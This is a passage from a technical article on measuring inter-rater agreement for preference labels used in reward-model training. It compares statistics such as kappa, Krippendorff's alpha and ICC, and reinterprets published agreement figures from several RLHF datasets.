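A reward model can still learn from raters' shared dislike of manipulative responses, so the 0.20 isn't meaningless. To find out whether raters agree on individual prompts, a project should compare the 0.20 with the agreement that general preferences between sources would produce alone.

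### From label format to statistic

The type of label narrows the choice of statistic, but another figure is often needed to interpret the result.

| Label | Statistic | Also report |
|---|---|---|
| Better of two, no ties | Fleiss' kappa or nominal alpha | Raw agreement |
| Best of four | Fleiss' kappa or nominal alpha | Raw agreement |
| Better of two, with ties | Ordinal alpha | Share of ties |
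| Graded preference, same two raters throughout | Weighted kappa, with the weights stated | Agreement on direction |
| Graded preference, changing raters | Ordinal alpha | Agreement on direction |
| Score for one response | Ordinal alpha, or interval alpha if the steps are equal | Each rater's average score |
| Full ranking, no ties | Mean rho or mean tau | Agreement on the best response |
| Full ranking with ties | Tau-b or ordinal alpha | Share of ties |

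The table omits W because mean rho contains the same information and has a fixed value at chance. If a paper reports only W, a reader needs the number of raters to convert it to mean rho.

### When an ordinal statistic misleads

Ordinal statistics can understate agreement when raters use the grades differently. One rater might only ever say "slightly better" and another only "much better", though they always choose the same winner. If their grades are ±1 and ±3, and each response wins half the time, quadratic kappa and ordinal alpha are both about 0.60. A reward model that uses only the direction of each preference would receive identical labels from the two raters. The difference in grades matters if training gives stronger preferences more weight.

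Large grades can also hide poor agreement on close pairs. Suppose 20 of 100 pairs have an obvious winner, which both raters grade as much better. For each of the other 80, each rater picks a winner at random and grades it as slightly better. The raters will pick the same winner in about 60 of the 100 pairs, an agreement of 0.20 after correction for chance. Quadratic kappa will nevertheless be about 0.69, because the 20 easy pairs have the largest grades. Ordinal alpha will be about 0.56, which still makes the raters look much more consistent about winners than they are.

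Tau and rho are misleading when only the best response matters, because they give disagreements at the top and bottom of a ranking equal weight. In the earlier example, Raters 1 and 2 disagree about the best response, while Raters 1 and 3 disagree only about the order of the two worst. Both pairs of raters have a tau of 0.67 and a rho of 0.80. If a project keeps just the winner for training, only the first disagreement changes the label.

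One very weak response can also produce high agreement. In *Graph2Counsel* (Mandal, Arnaout and colleagues, 2026), clinical psychologists ranked sets of four AI-written counselling dialogues, one from each of four datasets, on qualities such as authenticity and the counsellor's competence. Each set was ranked independently by two of the four psychologists and took 21 minutes on average. The researchers report an ordinal alpha of 0.70, which they call substantial agreement.

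However, dialogues from one dataset had average ranks between 3.97 and 3.99, so they almost always came last. If two people always put the same dialogue last and ranked the other three at random, their mean rho would be 0.60. An alpha of 0.70 over all four then implies a mean rho of only about 0.25 among the three better dialogues.

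## Estimating agreement when raters come and go

Most examples in the last two sections had two or three raters who judged every item, which is rare in preference projects. Suppose the project from the second section, with 40 raters and 30,000 items, sends 1,500 of those items to a second rater. Forty raters form 780 pairs, so each pair shares about two items on average. If 20 of the raters leave before the other 20 arrive, 400 of those pairs share no items.

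### A grid with gaps

In this example, four raters judge eight comparisons. F means the rater preferred the first response, S means the second, and a dash means the project never sent the rater that comparison.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | F | S | – | – | – | F | – | – |
| Rater 2 | F | S | F | – | – | – | – | F |
| Rater 3 | – | F | F | F | S | – | – | – |
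| Rater 4 | – | – | – | F | S | – | S | – |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters on items they both judged. Here it is 1 for Raters 1 and 2, 1 for Raters 3 and 4, and 0 for Rater 3 with either Rater 1 or Rater 2. Rater 4 has no kappa with Rater 1 or Rater 2 because Rater 4 judged none of the same comparisons as they did. Each value is based on at most two comparisons.

*Sparse Probability of Agreement* (Nørregaard and Derczynski, 2022) lists several ways to adapt Cohen's kappa to missing labels, such as dropping items that lack a label or treating "missing" as its own label. In a preference dataset, nearly every cell in the table of raters and items is empty, so if "missing" counted as a label, kappa would mainly measure how the project assigned the work.

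Krippendorff's alpha uses every item with at least two labels, whoever gave them. For unordered labels, *What is the ground truth?* (2021), a study of how people tag sound recordings, gives the formula

alpha = 1 − (n − 1) · (n − M) / (n² − Σ n_c²)

Comparisons 6, 7 and 8 drop out because they have one label each. That leaves n = 11 labels, and the n_c in the formula are 7 for F and 4 for S. M is the sum, over the remaining comparisons, of the number of labels times the share of label pairs that match. Comparison 2 has three labels and one matching pair out of three, so it adds 3 × 1/3 = 1. The other four add 2 each, so M is 9 and alpha is 1 − (10 × 2)/56, or 0.64.

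Nørregaard and Derczynski consider Fleiss' kappa unsuitable whenever raters see only part of the data. That seems too strict, because kappa's formula uses only the counts of labels on each item. It works with changing raters as long as every item in the overlap set has the same number of labels, which isn't true of this grid. They also mention a dataset of Brazilian stock-market tweets whose makers thought they couldn't measure agreement because annotators had labelled different sets. Some of the tweets had up to six labels, so the makers could have used alpha.

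### Gaps that aren't random

Alpha gives more weight to items with more labels. Raw agreement in the grid is 82% with those weights, 87% if every item counts equally, and 71% if every pair of labels counts equally. Nørregaard and Derczynski prove that if the number of labels on an item is unrelated to how much raters agree about it, the choice of weights makes no difference on average, and the result matches what a full grid would give.

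A project breaks this condition if it calls in a third rater whenever the first two disagree. Suppose two raters agree on 73 of 100 comparisons, and a third rater sides with one of them on each of the other 27. One of the three label pairs on each disputed comparison then matches. Raw agreement becomes 82% if every comparison counts equally, 76% with alpha's weights, and 65% if every pair of labels counts equally. Using only the first two labels on each comparison gives the correct 73%.

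Raters can also create gaps by skipping comparisons. *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026), which deals with objects that people mark in images, treats a label as missing if nobody asked the rater for it. If the project did ask and the rater marked nothing, the blank counts as a label and can differ from other raters' labels. The same distinction matters for skipped comparisons. Raters will probably skip the closest ones, and if the project records those as missing, agreement will look too high.

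### Careless raters and camps

Alpha describes the agreement between two typical raters from the pool, with raters who label more counting for more. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) presents it as a way to judge how far a set of data can be trusted, and this doesn't require knowing who gave each label. For example, *An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020) calculated alpha for anonymous reviews of conference papers twice, once as if a different person had written every review and once as if the same three people had written them all. The two results were within 1% of each other.

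A single careless rater therefore barely lowers overall agreement. If 39 raters agree with one another 73% of the time and a fortieth clicks at random, overall agreement falls only to about 72%, because the fortieth rater is in just 5% of the pairings.

An overall agreement rate can hide a split between two groups of raters. Suppose half of the raters prefer short answers and half prefer detailed ones, and that raters agree 90% of the time within a group and 56% across groups. Overall agreement is again 73%, and so is each rater's own average, so checking raters one at a time doesn't reveal the split. A table of agreement between every pair of raters would, but the project can't estimate those rates reliably when most pairs have only two comparisons in common. It could instead calculate how often each rater picks the longer response. If the project assigns comparisons at random, this works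 even when raters have none in common.

Schmidt and colleagues checked whether any one of their 46 contractors, who graded search results from 0 to 4, had a large effect on alpha. Alpha was 0.571 for the whole group and stayed between 0.554 and 0.581 when they left out any one person. A contractor with an average workload who graded at random would have lowered alpha by about 0.03, so the narrow range suggests there was no such person. Staff had already excluded one annotator during quality control. The check would miss a split between two groups that grade differently, because removing one person hardly changes the balance between them.

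### How precise the figures are

If two raters agree on 73 of 100 shared comparisons, the standard error of the agreement rate is √(0.73 × 0.27 / 100), or 4.4 percentage points. Dividing this by 1 − Pe, which is 0.5 here, gives a standard error of about 0.09 for the chance-corrected coefficient. The coefficient is 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.29 to 0.63.

| Shared comparisons | Standard error, raw | Standard error, chance-corrected | Gap needed to tell two raters apart |
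|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8.9 points | 0.18 | 25 points |
| 100 | 4.4 points | 0.09 | 12 points |
| 400 | 2.2 points | 0.04 | 6 points |
| 1,600 | 1.1 points | 0.02 | 3 points |

The last column applies when the project checks two raters on separate sets of comparisons. If one scores 73% and the other 65% on 100 comparisons each, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Luck matters even more when a manager looks for the worst rater in a large pool. If 40 equally good raters would each match others 73% of the time in the long run, then on 100 comparisons each, the lowest score will typically be about 63% and the highest about 83%, so the manager might dismiss a rater who is as good as the rest.

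Liu and colleagues estimated how many items a company would need to check to recognise raters who give too few careful labels. They assumed the best case, in which the checker knows what share of people prefer each response. On three of four preference datasets, it still took 100 to 500 items per rater. It took far fewer on the fourth because most of its comparisons had a clear winner. Checking a rater who produces 1,000 labels a week could mean repeating up to half of that work every week. They point out that a company with enough experts to do that could have them label the data instead.

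### Resampling by prompt

The standard errors above assume that every comparison is independent, but pairs from one ranking aren't. A bootstrap can allow for this by treating the prompt as the unit. With 100 shared prompts, it works as follows:

1. Draw 100 prompts at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the labels and all the pairs that belong to each prompt drawn.
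3. Recalculate agreement.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

Schmidt and colleagues resampled whole search queries in this way because grades for the same query are related. Their interval for the alpha of 0.571 ran from 0.535 to 0.604. The interval accounts for chance in the choice of queries but treats the 46 contractors as fixed, so the alpha for a new group of contractors could fall outside it.

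The bootstrap can also test whether replacing a rater changes agreement. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) replaced one person's labels with another rater's labels for the same items and compared the two alphas. It used the same resampled items for both, so that differences in difficulty cancelled out, and then tested whether the change in alpha was small enough to call the two raters equivalent. The replacement was a language model, which passed on film ratings but not on fact-checking. A project could use the same test for a new contractor if the newcomer labels items the departing rater has already labelled.

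### Did the raters change, or the items?

Suppose agreement falls from 70% in January to 53% in June, after many new raters have joined. The new raters could be the cause, but so could training, if it has made the policy's responses more alike. The Bradley-Terry model predicts the same fall, with no change in the raters' standards, if the gap in strength between two responses shrinks from 1.5 to 0.5.

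*An Open Review of OpenReview* found a similar decline in alpha, from 0.56 in 2017 to 0.39 in 2020. The papers under review changed every year, and presumably many of the reviewers did too, so alpha alone doesn't show what caused the decline.

Individual raters can look careless for the same reason. Under Liu and colleagues' model from the second section, a rater who is always careful matches an expert 65% of the time on comparisons where 77% of people prefer the same response. A rater who is careful on only 60% of labels also matches the expert 65% of the time on easier comparisons, where 85% of people prefer the same response.

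To separate the two causes, a project can give some of the old comparisons to the new raters. In this invented example, the project measures agreement within each group:

| Raters | Comparisons | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| January group | January | 72% |
| June group | January | 70% |
| June group | June | 60% |

Of the 12-point fall, 2 points come from the change of raters and 10 from the change of comparisons. With 400 comparisons in each row, the 2 points could be chance. If some of the January raters are still available, their labels on the June comparisons would show whether the newcomers have particular trouble with newer responses. A longer project can repeat some comparisons from each batch in the next. This links groups of raters who never worked at the same time, though each link adds sampling error.

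Measuring agreement within each group can still miss a change that all the newcomers share. The June group might agree among themselves on 70% of the January comparisons but match the January group's labels on only 55%. *Cross-replication Reliability* (2021) measures agreement between groups by comparing every label from one group with every label from the other on the same item. It allows the number of labels to vary between items, so it suits a changing pool. Stiennon and colleagues' drift check couldn't measure agreement between groups because it repeated a type of comparison instead of the same items.

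Schmidt and colleagues used shared questions to solve a similar problem. An AI judge had ranked documents separately for each search query, so its scores for different queries weren't comparable. They had the judge answer the same five yes-or-no questions about documents from every query, and applied item response theory, a method for scoring exams in which candidates answer shared questions. This put all the documents on one scale and raised the correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade from 0.538 to 0.795.

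It is sometimes reasonable to assume that only the rater changes, as Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) do in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* for tasks such as naming the object in a small photograph. They found nine people who had passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of a session. They selected these nine for that fall, so luck may explain part of it. The assumption doesn't suit preference labels if the responses being compared come from a policy that is still training, because the responses change too.

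### Models with rater and item effects

With dozens of raters joining at different times, comparing groups two at a time becomes awkward. A variance-components model uses the whole grid at once. It treats each score as an overall average plus an effect of the item, an effect of the rater and a leftover part, and estimates how much each of these varies. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the total variance that comes from the items:

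ICC = V(item) / [V(item) + V(rater) + V(leftover)]

If the item variance is 1.2, the rater variance 0.3 and the leftover variance 0.5, the ICC is 0.60. Teaching every rater to be equally strict would remove the rater variance and raise the ICC to 0.71. Any further gain would have to come from reducing the leftover variance. A one-way ICC combines the rater and leftover variances and treats raters as interchangeable. *k-Rater Reliability* (Wong and Paritosh, 2022) calls interchangeability a common assumption in crowdsourcing.

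The model assumes that the steps on the scale are equal, that rater and item effects add up, and that strict raters don't systematically receive worse responses. Groups must also share some items or raters, because otherwise the model can't distinguish a stricter group from one that received worse responses.

Strictness mostly cancels out when raters choose between two responses, so a model for choices has to describe how reliable each rater is. Dawid and Skene published one in 1979. It assumes that every item has one correct label and estimates, for each possible correct label, how often each rater gives each label. The fitting procedure first guesses the correct labels, for example by majority vote, and uses them to estimate the raters' reliability. It then uses those estimates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the results stabilize.

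Suppose the model finds that one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. If the first picks A and the other two pick B, and A and B were equally likely to begin with, the odds in favour of A are

(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6)² = 4 to 1

The model therefore sides with the reliable rater against the majority.

This works well for identifying cats in photographs, but its assumptions fit preferences badly. The model assumes that each item has one correct label, so if six raters prefer long answers and four prefer short ones, it will probably treat the majority's taste as correct and the other four raters as unreliable. It also assumes that raters make mistakes independently and that items with the same correct label are equally hard. It can't estimate the reliability of a rater whose items no one else rated.

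### One label or a panel

Everything so far concerns the reliability of a single label. An average of several labels is more reliable, because individual differences partly cancel out. If r is the ICC for one rating, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of k ratings:

reliability of the average = k · r / [1 + (k − 1) · r]

In Schmidt and colleagues' data, alpha for one grade was 0.571 and the ICC was 0.572. The reliability of a panel's average grade was 0.802, close to the 0.80 that the formula predicts for three graders. The researchers acknowledged that a single grade fell below Krippendorff's standard and based their analyses on panels. These were grades for search results, so preference labels for language models could behave differently.

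Wong and Paritosh tested the idea by collecting a dataset twice. Each time, crowdworkers rated how similar the words were in 353 pairs, with 13 ratings per pair. Reliability was 0.574 for one rating and 0.940 for the average of 13. According to the formula, the second and third ratings raise reliability from 0.57 to 0.80, and the next ten add only about 0.15.

The higher figure applies only to data that a panel labelled. Most of Ziegler and colleagues' queries had only one label, so the single-label figure applies to most of that dataset. Wong and Paritosh recommend publishing both figures when a project combines labels.

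They know of no equivalent formula for majority votes, which projects often use for choices between two responses. Raw agreement alone isn't enough to predict how much a vote will help. If two raters agree 73% of the time because about 84% of people prefer the stronger response in every comparison, the majority votes of two separate three-person panels will agree 87% of the time. But 73% agreement could also come from a dataset in which everyone agrees on 46% of the comparisons and people are evenly split on the rest. The two panels would agree on only half of the evenly split comparisons, so their overall agreement would still be 73%, and the project would have paid for three times as many labels without getting more reliable winners.

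## The agreement levels reported, put on one scale

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues agreed with each other 62% of the time on the best of four story continuations and 61% of the time on the best of four summaries. In 2020, researchers on Stiennon and colleagues' project agreed with each other 73% of the time on the better of two summaries. Chance agreement is 25% with four responses and 50% with two. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, 62% becomes 0.49 and 73% becomes 0.46, and the published margins of error of 5 and 4 percentage points become 0.07 and 0.08. The two groups therefore agreed about equally on this scale, although their raw figures are 11 points apart.

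The same correction puts most of the other published figures on this scale. Two of the newer projects have not been described yet. For *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), de Langis, Walker and colleagues had three new people label each of 1,000 pairs from the data for Anthropic's chat assistant. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), Wang, Zeng and colleagues collected graded preferences on 40,476 pairs from more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions.

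| Project | Year | Task | Pairing | Ties | Raw agreement | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | 2019 | Best of four | Two raters | Not offered | 38% stories, 46% summaries | 0.17\*, 0.28\* |
| Same | 2019 | Best of four | Author and rater | Not offered | 44% stories, 38% summaries | 0.25\*, 0.17\* |
| Same | 2019 | Best of four | Two authors | Not offered | 62% stories, 61% summaries | 0.49\*, 0.48\* |
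| Stiennon and colleagues | 2020 | Better of two | Two raters | Left out | 72% | 0.44\* |
| Same | 2020 | Better of two | Researcher and rater | Left out | 77% | 0.54\* |
| Same | 2020 | Better of two | Two researchers | Left out | 73% | 0.46\* |
| Nakano and colleagues | 2021 | Better of two | Two raters | Half a match | 73% | 0.41–0.46\* |
| Same | 2021 | Better of two | Researcher and rater | Half a match | 74% | 0.43–0.48\* |
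| InstructGPT | 2022 | Ranking of 4–9 | Two training raters | Allowed, rule unclear | 72.6% | 0.45\* |
| Same | 2022 | Ranking of 4–9 | Two held-out raters | Allowed, rule unclear | 77.3% | 0.55\* |
| Anthropic's chat assistant | 2022 | Better of two | Researcher and rater | Not offered | 63% | 0.26\* |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2-Preference | 2025 | Graded pair | Raters, before filtering | Not offered | – | 0.489 (quadratic) |
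| Same | 2025 | Graded pair | Raters, after filtering | Not offered | – | 0.878 (quadratic) |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer3-Preference | 2025 | Graded pair | Raters, after filtering | Not offered | – | 0.890 (quadratic) |
| de Langis and colleagues | 2025 | Better of two | Two new raters | Not offered | about 62%\* | 0.25 (alpha) |
| Same | 2025 | Better of two | New rater and original label | Not offered | 59% | 0.18\* |
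| Schmidt and colleagues | 2026 | Two lists of search results | Two contractors | Near-equal scores | 72.1% | 0.421 (kappa) |

An asterisk marks a value calculated from the published figure and the chance level for that kind of label. In the rows up to 2022, raters judged much weaker models than today's, so those rows don't show how often people agree about current responses.

If each figure is read in the most likely way, no average from unfiltered labels reaches 0.67, the lowest value from which Krippendorff would draw even tentative conclusions. Both values above 0.8 come from projects that discarded disagreeing labels before measuring agreement. The figures don't rise steadily over the years, but the tasks differ too much to infer a trend from the table.

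### Two versions of the 2019 figures

Ziegler and colleagues published conflicting figures for how often they agreed with their raters. In the main text, they give 38% for stories and 46% for summaries. In an appendix, they give 44% for stories and 38% for summaries, and report the main text's figures as the agreement between pairs of raters.

The appendix is probably right. Its margins of error are 2 points for pairs of raters and 5 points for any pairing that involves an author. The 5-point margin fits the only 100 queries that the authors labelled, because an agreement rate of 62% on 100 queries has a standard error of 4.9 points. A 2-point margin needs far more data, which the raters' shared queries could supply. Someone most likely copied the wrong row into the main text.

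The mistake hides a difference between the two tasks. On stories, the corrected values are 0.49 for two authors, 0.25 for an author and a rater, and 0.17 for two raters. Raters who shared the authors' standard but applied it less carefully would produce this order. On summaries, the raters agreed with each other (0.28) more than with the authors (0.17), as they would if many of them used a shortcut that the authors didn't, such as checking for copied text.

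The evidence for this is weak, because the raw gap of 8 points is only about one and a half times its standard error. The responses in the 100 queries also all came from the model before training, so they can't show whether the gap widened once the policy learned to copy.

### What counts as a match

Stiennon and colleagues left out every comparison on which either person was indifferent, and ignored how confident people were in the rest. Nakano and colleagues kept the comparisons with ties and counted half a match when one person called a tie and the other made a choice.

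The invented table of 100 pairs in the section on chance correction shows how much this matters. Counting half matches puts its two raters between the two results given there:

| Treatment of ties | Raw agreement | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| A third label | 68% | 0.50 |
| Half a match against a choice | 80% | 0.58 |
| Left out | 88% | 0.76 |

All three rows describe the same labels. The gap between the first and last is larger than most of the gaps between projects.

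The half-match rule is the same as linear weights on a three-point scale. If a share t of the labels are ties, the other labels split evenly, and two ties count as a full match, chance agreement is (1 + t²)/2. Correcting for chance turns the 73% for Nakano and colleagues' raters into 0.46 if ties are very rare and 0.41 if 30% of labels are ties. The main table gives this range.

Stiennon and colleagues' rule would probably have given a higher figure for the same raters. For example, if exactly one rater called a tie in 30% of comparisons and both did in 5%, excluding those comparisons would raise raw agreement from 73% to 82%. The underlying agreement in the two projects may therefore differ, even though their raw figures are almost identical.

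InstructGPT's figures are harder to interpret because the team didn't say how it compared two rankings. Its training raters agreed 72.6% of the time, and the held-out raters, whose labels it never used for training, agreed 77.3% of the time. The team can't have required identical rankings, because two raters would produce those far less than 73% of the time. It probably counted how often two raters put a pair of responses in the same order, since it compared its figures with the 73% agreement among Stiennon and colleagues' researchers.

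| What the percentage might measure | Chance agreement | Training raters | Held-out raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of each pair, without ties | 50% | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Order of each pair, with 20% ties as a third label | 36% | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Best of four | 25% | 0.63 | 0.70 |

The main table uses the first row. Whatever the rule was, the held-out raters agreed 4.7 points more often than the training raters, and given the published margins of 1.5 and 1.3 points, this difference is probably not due to chance. Those margins could be too narrow if the team treated pairs from one ranking as independent. The two groups may also have judged different responses, in which case the comparison is weak evidence of a difference between the raters themselves.

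### Easy and hard comparisons in one project

The 73% and 77% in Stiennon and colleagues' main text come from a single kind of comparison, in which their smaller supervised baseline generated both summaries. They used it because it had the most labels from researchers. The raters' figure is 4 points higher, but that difference is smaller than its standard error of about 4.5, so it doesn't show that the raters understood the researchers' standard better than the researchers did.

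An appendix gives agreement rates for other comparisons. Researchers agreed with one another least often when comparing two summaries sampled from the same trained policy at a high temperature, which makes the wording more random. They agreed more often when comparing a summary from the baseline with one by the original Reddit poster.

| Researchers comparing | Raw agreement | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
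| Two summaries from one trained policy | about 65% | 0.30 |
| A baseline summary and the poster's own | about 80% | 0.60 |
| Summaries they had discussed with each other | about 95% | 0.90 |

The corrected value doubles from the first row to the second, although the researchers and their instructions stayed the same. A project can therefore report much higher agreement just by comparing models that differ more in quality. In the last row, the researchers had already heard each other's reasons, so the value doesn't measure independent agreement. It does suggest that discussion could settle many of their disagreements.

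The raters' agreement with researchers covered a similar range, from about 65% (0.30 after correction) for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% (0.70) for the most proficient on the easiest. The estimated average over the whole training dataset, weighting each rater by the number of labels they gave, was 73%.

Combining labels raised agreement with the researchers somewhat. On comparisons with enough shared labels, a single rater matched the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three raters matched them 77% of the time. After correcting for chance, agreement rose from 0.44 to 0.54.

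### Agreement on Anthropic's data

The 63% for Anthropic's chat assistant is the agreement between the company's researchers and its crowdworkers, not between two raters. It comes from about 320 comparisons, so its standard error is about 2.7 points, or 0.05 after correction for chance. The most comparable figures from 2019 are for agreement between an author and a rater. Anthropic's corrected figure of 0.26 is almost the same as the 0.25 for stories, although the raw percentages are 63% and 44%.

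The team had already removed comparisons on which the crowdworker expressed only the weakest preference, which should have raised agreement. But the choice of comparisons may also have lowered it. The team suspected that the 320 comparisons were a poor sample, because its reward model was several points less accurate on them than on the full test set.

de Langis and colleagues provide a second measurement. They recruited 300 people through Prolific, who each labelled ten pairs and revealed the blurred text by moving a mouse over it. The 1,000 pairs came from the half of Anthropic's data about helpfulness, without the longest texts or pairs of very short replies. Alpha was 0.25. With two options and no ties, that implies raw agreement of about 62%.

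The new raters matched the original labels 59% of the time, slightly less often than they agreed with each other. De Langis and colleagues compare this with Anthropic's 63% and call the agreement reasonable. But the two percentages measure different things, because the 63% involves researchers and the 59% involves two people recruited online. The original raters had written the human side of the conversations, so they knew what they wanted from the reply, while the new raters had to guess. This could explain why the new raters agreed more with each other.

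After correction, all three figures for this data lie between 0.18 and 0.26. The new raters did no better than the original crowdworkers, so carelessness among the original group is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The paired responses may be close in quality, or the instructions may leave too much to the raters' judgment.

The kappa of 0.421 from Schmidt and colleagues is based on a different kind of judgement. Their contractors graded documents one at a time, without knowing which list each came from, and a formula turned the grades into a score for each list. Each score depends on five documents, so some errors in individual grades cancel out, which can't happen when a rater chooses directly between two chatbot replies. The raw agreement and kappa together imply chance agreement of about 52%. Using exactly 50% would have given a kappa of 0.44.

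### The same raters in two formats

Correcting for chance sets chance agreement to zero in every format, but it doesn't make the formats equivalent. Suppose raters choose by softmax, with each response's strength as its score, and one of four responses is 2 units stronger than three equal ones. Each rater picks the strongest response 71% of the time and each of the others just under 10% of the time. Two raters therefore make the same best-of-four choice 0.71² + 3 × 0.096², or 53%, of the time, which gives an agreement score of 0.38 after correcting for chance.

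If the same raters see random pairs from the same four responses, half of the pairs include the strongest response, and raters agree on 79% of those. The other half contain two equal responses, and raters agree on 50% of those. Average agreement is 64.5%, or 0.29 when corrected for chance.

The best-of-four format doesn't always come out ahead. The result depends on how the strengths are spaced:

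| Strengths of the four responses | Best of four | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One 2 units above three equal ones | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Evenly spaced, 1 unit apart | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| One 2 units below three equal ones | 0.08 | 0.29 |

In the last row, raters can easily reject the weak response, but a best-of-four choice doesn't record that agreement. They must pick one of the three equal responses, and they usually pick different ones. Pairwise comparisons record their agreement about the weak response half of the time, because half of the possible pairs include it.

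This limits what comparing 0.49 with 0.46 can establish. If one of the four story continuations was usually better than three equal ones, authors who agreed on 62% of best-of-four choices would agree on about 67% of random pairs. If the continuations were evenly spaced in quality, they would agree on about 81%. The 73% from 2020 falls between these figures, so the two groups may have been equally consistent, or either could have been more consistent.

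### Filtering in the HelpSteer projects

NVIDIA's two HelpSteer preference datasets have the highest values in the table. Each pair in both datasets received three to five grades on a scale from −3 to +3 with no zero, and the researchers kept the three most similar. They dropped any pair whose three grades spanned more than two points, averaged the grades of the rest, and left a pair out of training if its average rounded to zero.

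HelpSteer2-Preference discarded any label of "neither response is valid", while HelpSteer3-Preference removed the whole pair if even one rater chose that option.

For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues reported a quadratic kappa of 0.489 for the raw grades. It rose to 0.843 after they kept the three closest grades and applied the limit on their span, which removed 10% of the pairs, and to 0.878 after they also excluded the pairs that averaged zero. They concluded that removing outliers was an effective way to improve agreement.

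However, the measured agreement was bound to rise, because keeping only the three closest grades selects labels that agree. For example, if five raters each choose between two responses by flipping a coin, at least three must make the same choice. If only those three choices are kept, the measured agreement is always 100%.

Graded labels behave in much the same way. If raters choose among the six grades at random, raw kappa is 0 on average, but keeping the closest three and limiting their span changes it as follows:

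| Random raters per pair | Pairs that survive | Quadratic kappa, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28% | 0.83 |
| 4 | 67% | 0.86 |
| 5 | 100% | 0.89 |

With five raters, the limit on the span removes nothing, because at least three grades must favour the same response and grades on the same side of the scale are never more than two points apart. Numbering the grades from 1 to 6, which leaves no gap where zero would be, lowers each kappa by about 0.07.

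The raw kappa of 0.489 shows that the HelpSteer raters were not answering at random. The filtered kappa of 0.89 could not have shown this on its own, and 0.489 is the better figure to compare with other projects. It still isn't on quite the same scale as their figures, because quadratic kappa also accounts for how strongly raters prefer a response. If two raters' grades roughly follow a joint bell curve with a correlation of 0.489, they will pick the same winner about 66% of the time, which is 0.33 after correcting for chance agreement.

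Filtering may still produce better training labels, since an outlying grade can be a mistake. To find out, a project could give the same pairs to a second panel, process its grades the same way, and count how often the two panels pick the same winner. Two panels of random raters would each have a high kappa after filtering but would pick the same winner only half the time.

The filtering steps also affect the comparison between the two datasets. In the HelpSteer3-Preference paper, Wang and colleagues list a kappa of 0.890 for the new dataset and 0.878 for the old one. The new dataset includes pairs that averaged zero. According to the earlier paper, the old dataset's kappa is 0.878 without such pairs and 0.843 with them, so the like-for-like gap is probably 0.047 rather than 0.012.

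Even that gap doesn't necessarily mean that the newer raters disagreed less. Quadratic kappa is roughly

1 − G / (2V)

where G is the average squared gap between two raters' grades for the same pair and V is the variance of all the grades. Raters who use the ends of the scale more often raise V, and with it kappa, even if G stays the same.

This seems to explain a difference within HelpSteer3-Preference. Kappa was 0.896 for general requests in English but 0.857 for requests in other languages, which a different company's raters labelled. The raters of the English requests gave stronger grades, and the standard deviation of the final preferences was 2.04, compared with 1.70 for the other languages. These numbers imply a G of about 0.9 for both groups, so two raters whose grades passed the filter typically differed by about one point.

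## What disagreement between raters consists of

Two raters may label the same pair of responses differently because one was careless, because the responses were almost equally good, or because either rater might have chosen differently on another day. They may also have read the instructions differently, or want different things from a language model. An agreement figure combines all of these causes, so separating them requires other evidence. Some of the most useful evidence is how often a rater gives the same label when shown the same pair again.

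Suppose that 60% of all choices between two responses favour A. In one pool of raters, everyone picks A 60% of the time. In another, six raters in ten always pick A and the rest always pick B. Two raters from either pool will agree 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, of the time. But if the raters repeat the comparison, those in the first pool will match their own earlier choice only 52% of the time, while those in the second will match it every time. In general, if p is a rater's probability of picking A on a particular item, then

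agreement with oneself − agreement between raters = 2 × (variance of p across raters)

The formula assumes that raters don't remember their earlier answers. The larger the gap, the more of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between people, rather than from inconsistency that would also appear if one person did all the work twice.

| Source of disagreement | Would the rater repeat the label? | Evidence for it |
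|---|---|---|
| Careless error | Often not, unless it comes from a fixed habit | Mistakes on items with a plain answer |
| Nearly equal responses | Often not | Agreement falls on the same pairs for all raters |
| Unstable judgement | Often not | Labels change with time, wording or format |
| Different readings of the instructions | Usually | Agreement rises once the terms are clear |
| Different values | Usually | Differences survive discussion and recur on related items |

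### Careless error

A single preference label rarely proves that a rater was careless, but some responses are so bad that a high score is hard to explain any other way. Ghafouri and colleagues found such cases in PRISM, a public dataset in which people score chatbot responses out of 100, and described them in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, a position paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference. One response only repeated the user's message word for word, and the same person gave it 91 on one occasion and 50 on another.

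Skimming probably does not cause most disagreement. De Langis and colleagues had raters uncover blurred text with a mouse, and found that those who disagreed spent time on 57% of the words, compared with 58% for those who agreed. Raters who disagreed also read slightly more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315, and were more likely to go back and forth between the two responses, which looks more like hesitation than haste. However, returning to any part of the text after leaving it happened in 54% of trials and was more common among raters who agreed.

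These differences are small, and the study probably understates carelessness. The researchers excluded trials in which a rater read less than a tenth of the words, and uncovering text with a mouse makes it harder to skim.

### Responses of nearly equal quality

The clearest evidence that close pairs cause disagreement is that agreement falls when only the items change. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, agreement among researchers fell from about 80% to about 65% when the summaries they compared came from a single trained policy.

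Closeness in quality is hard to measure directly, and similar wording is a poor guide to it. Nearly identical answers can differ in one crucial number, while equally good answers can be very different. De Langis and colleagues used a program to measure how similar paired responses were in meaning, and found that raters re-read no more often when the responses were similar. Asking raters how strongly they prefer a response is more direct, but it relies on the same judgement that may be unstable.

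### Repeating a comparison after three days

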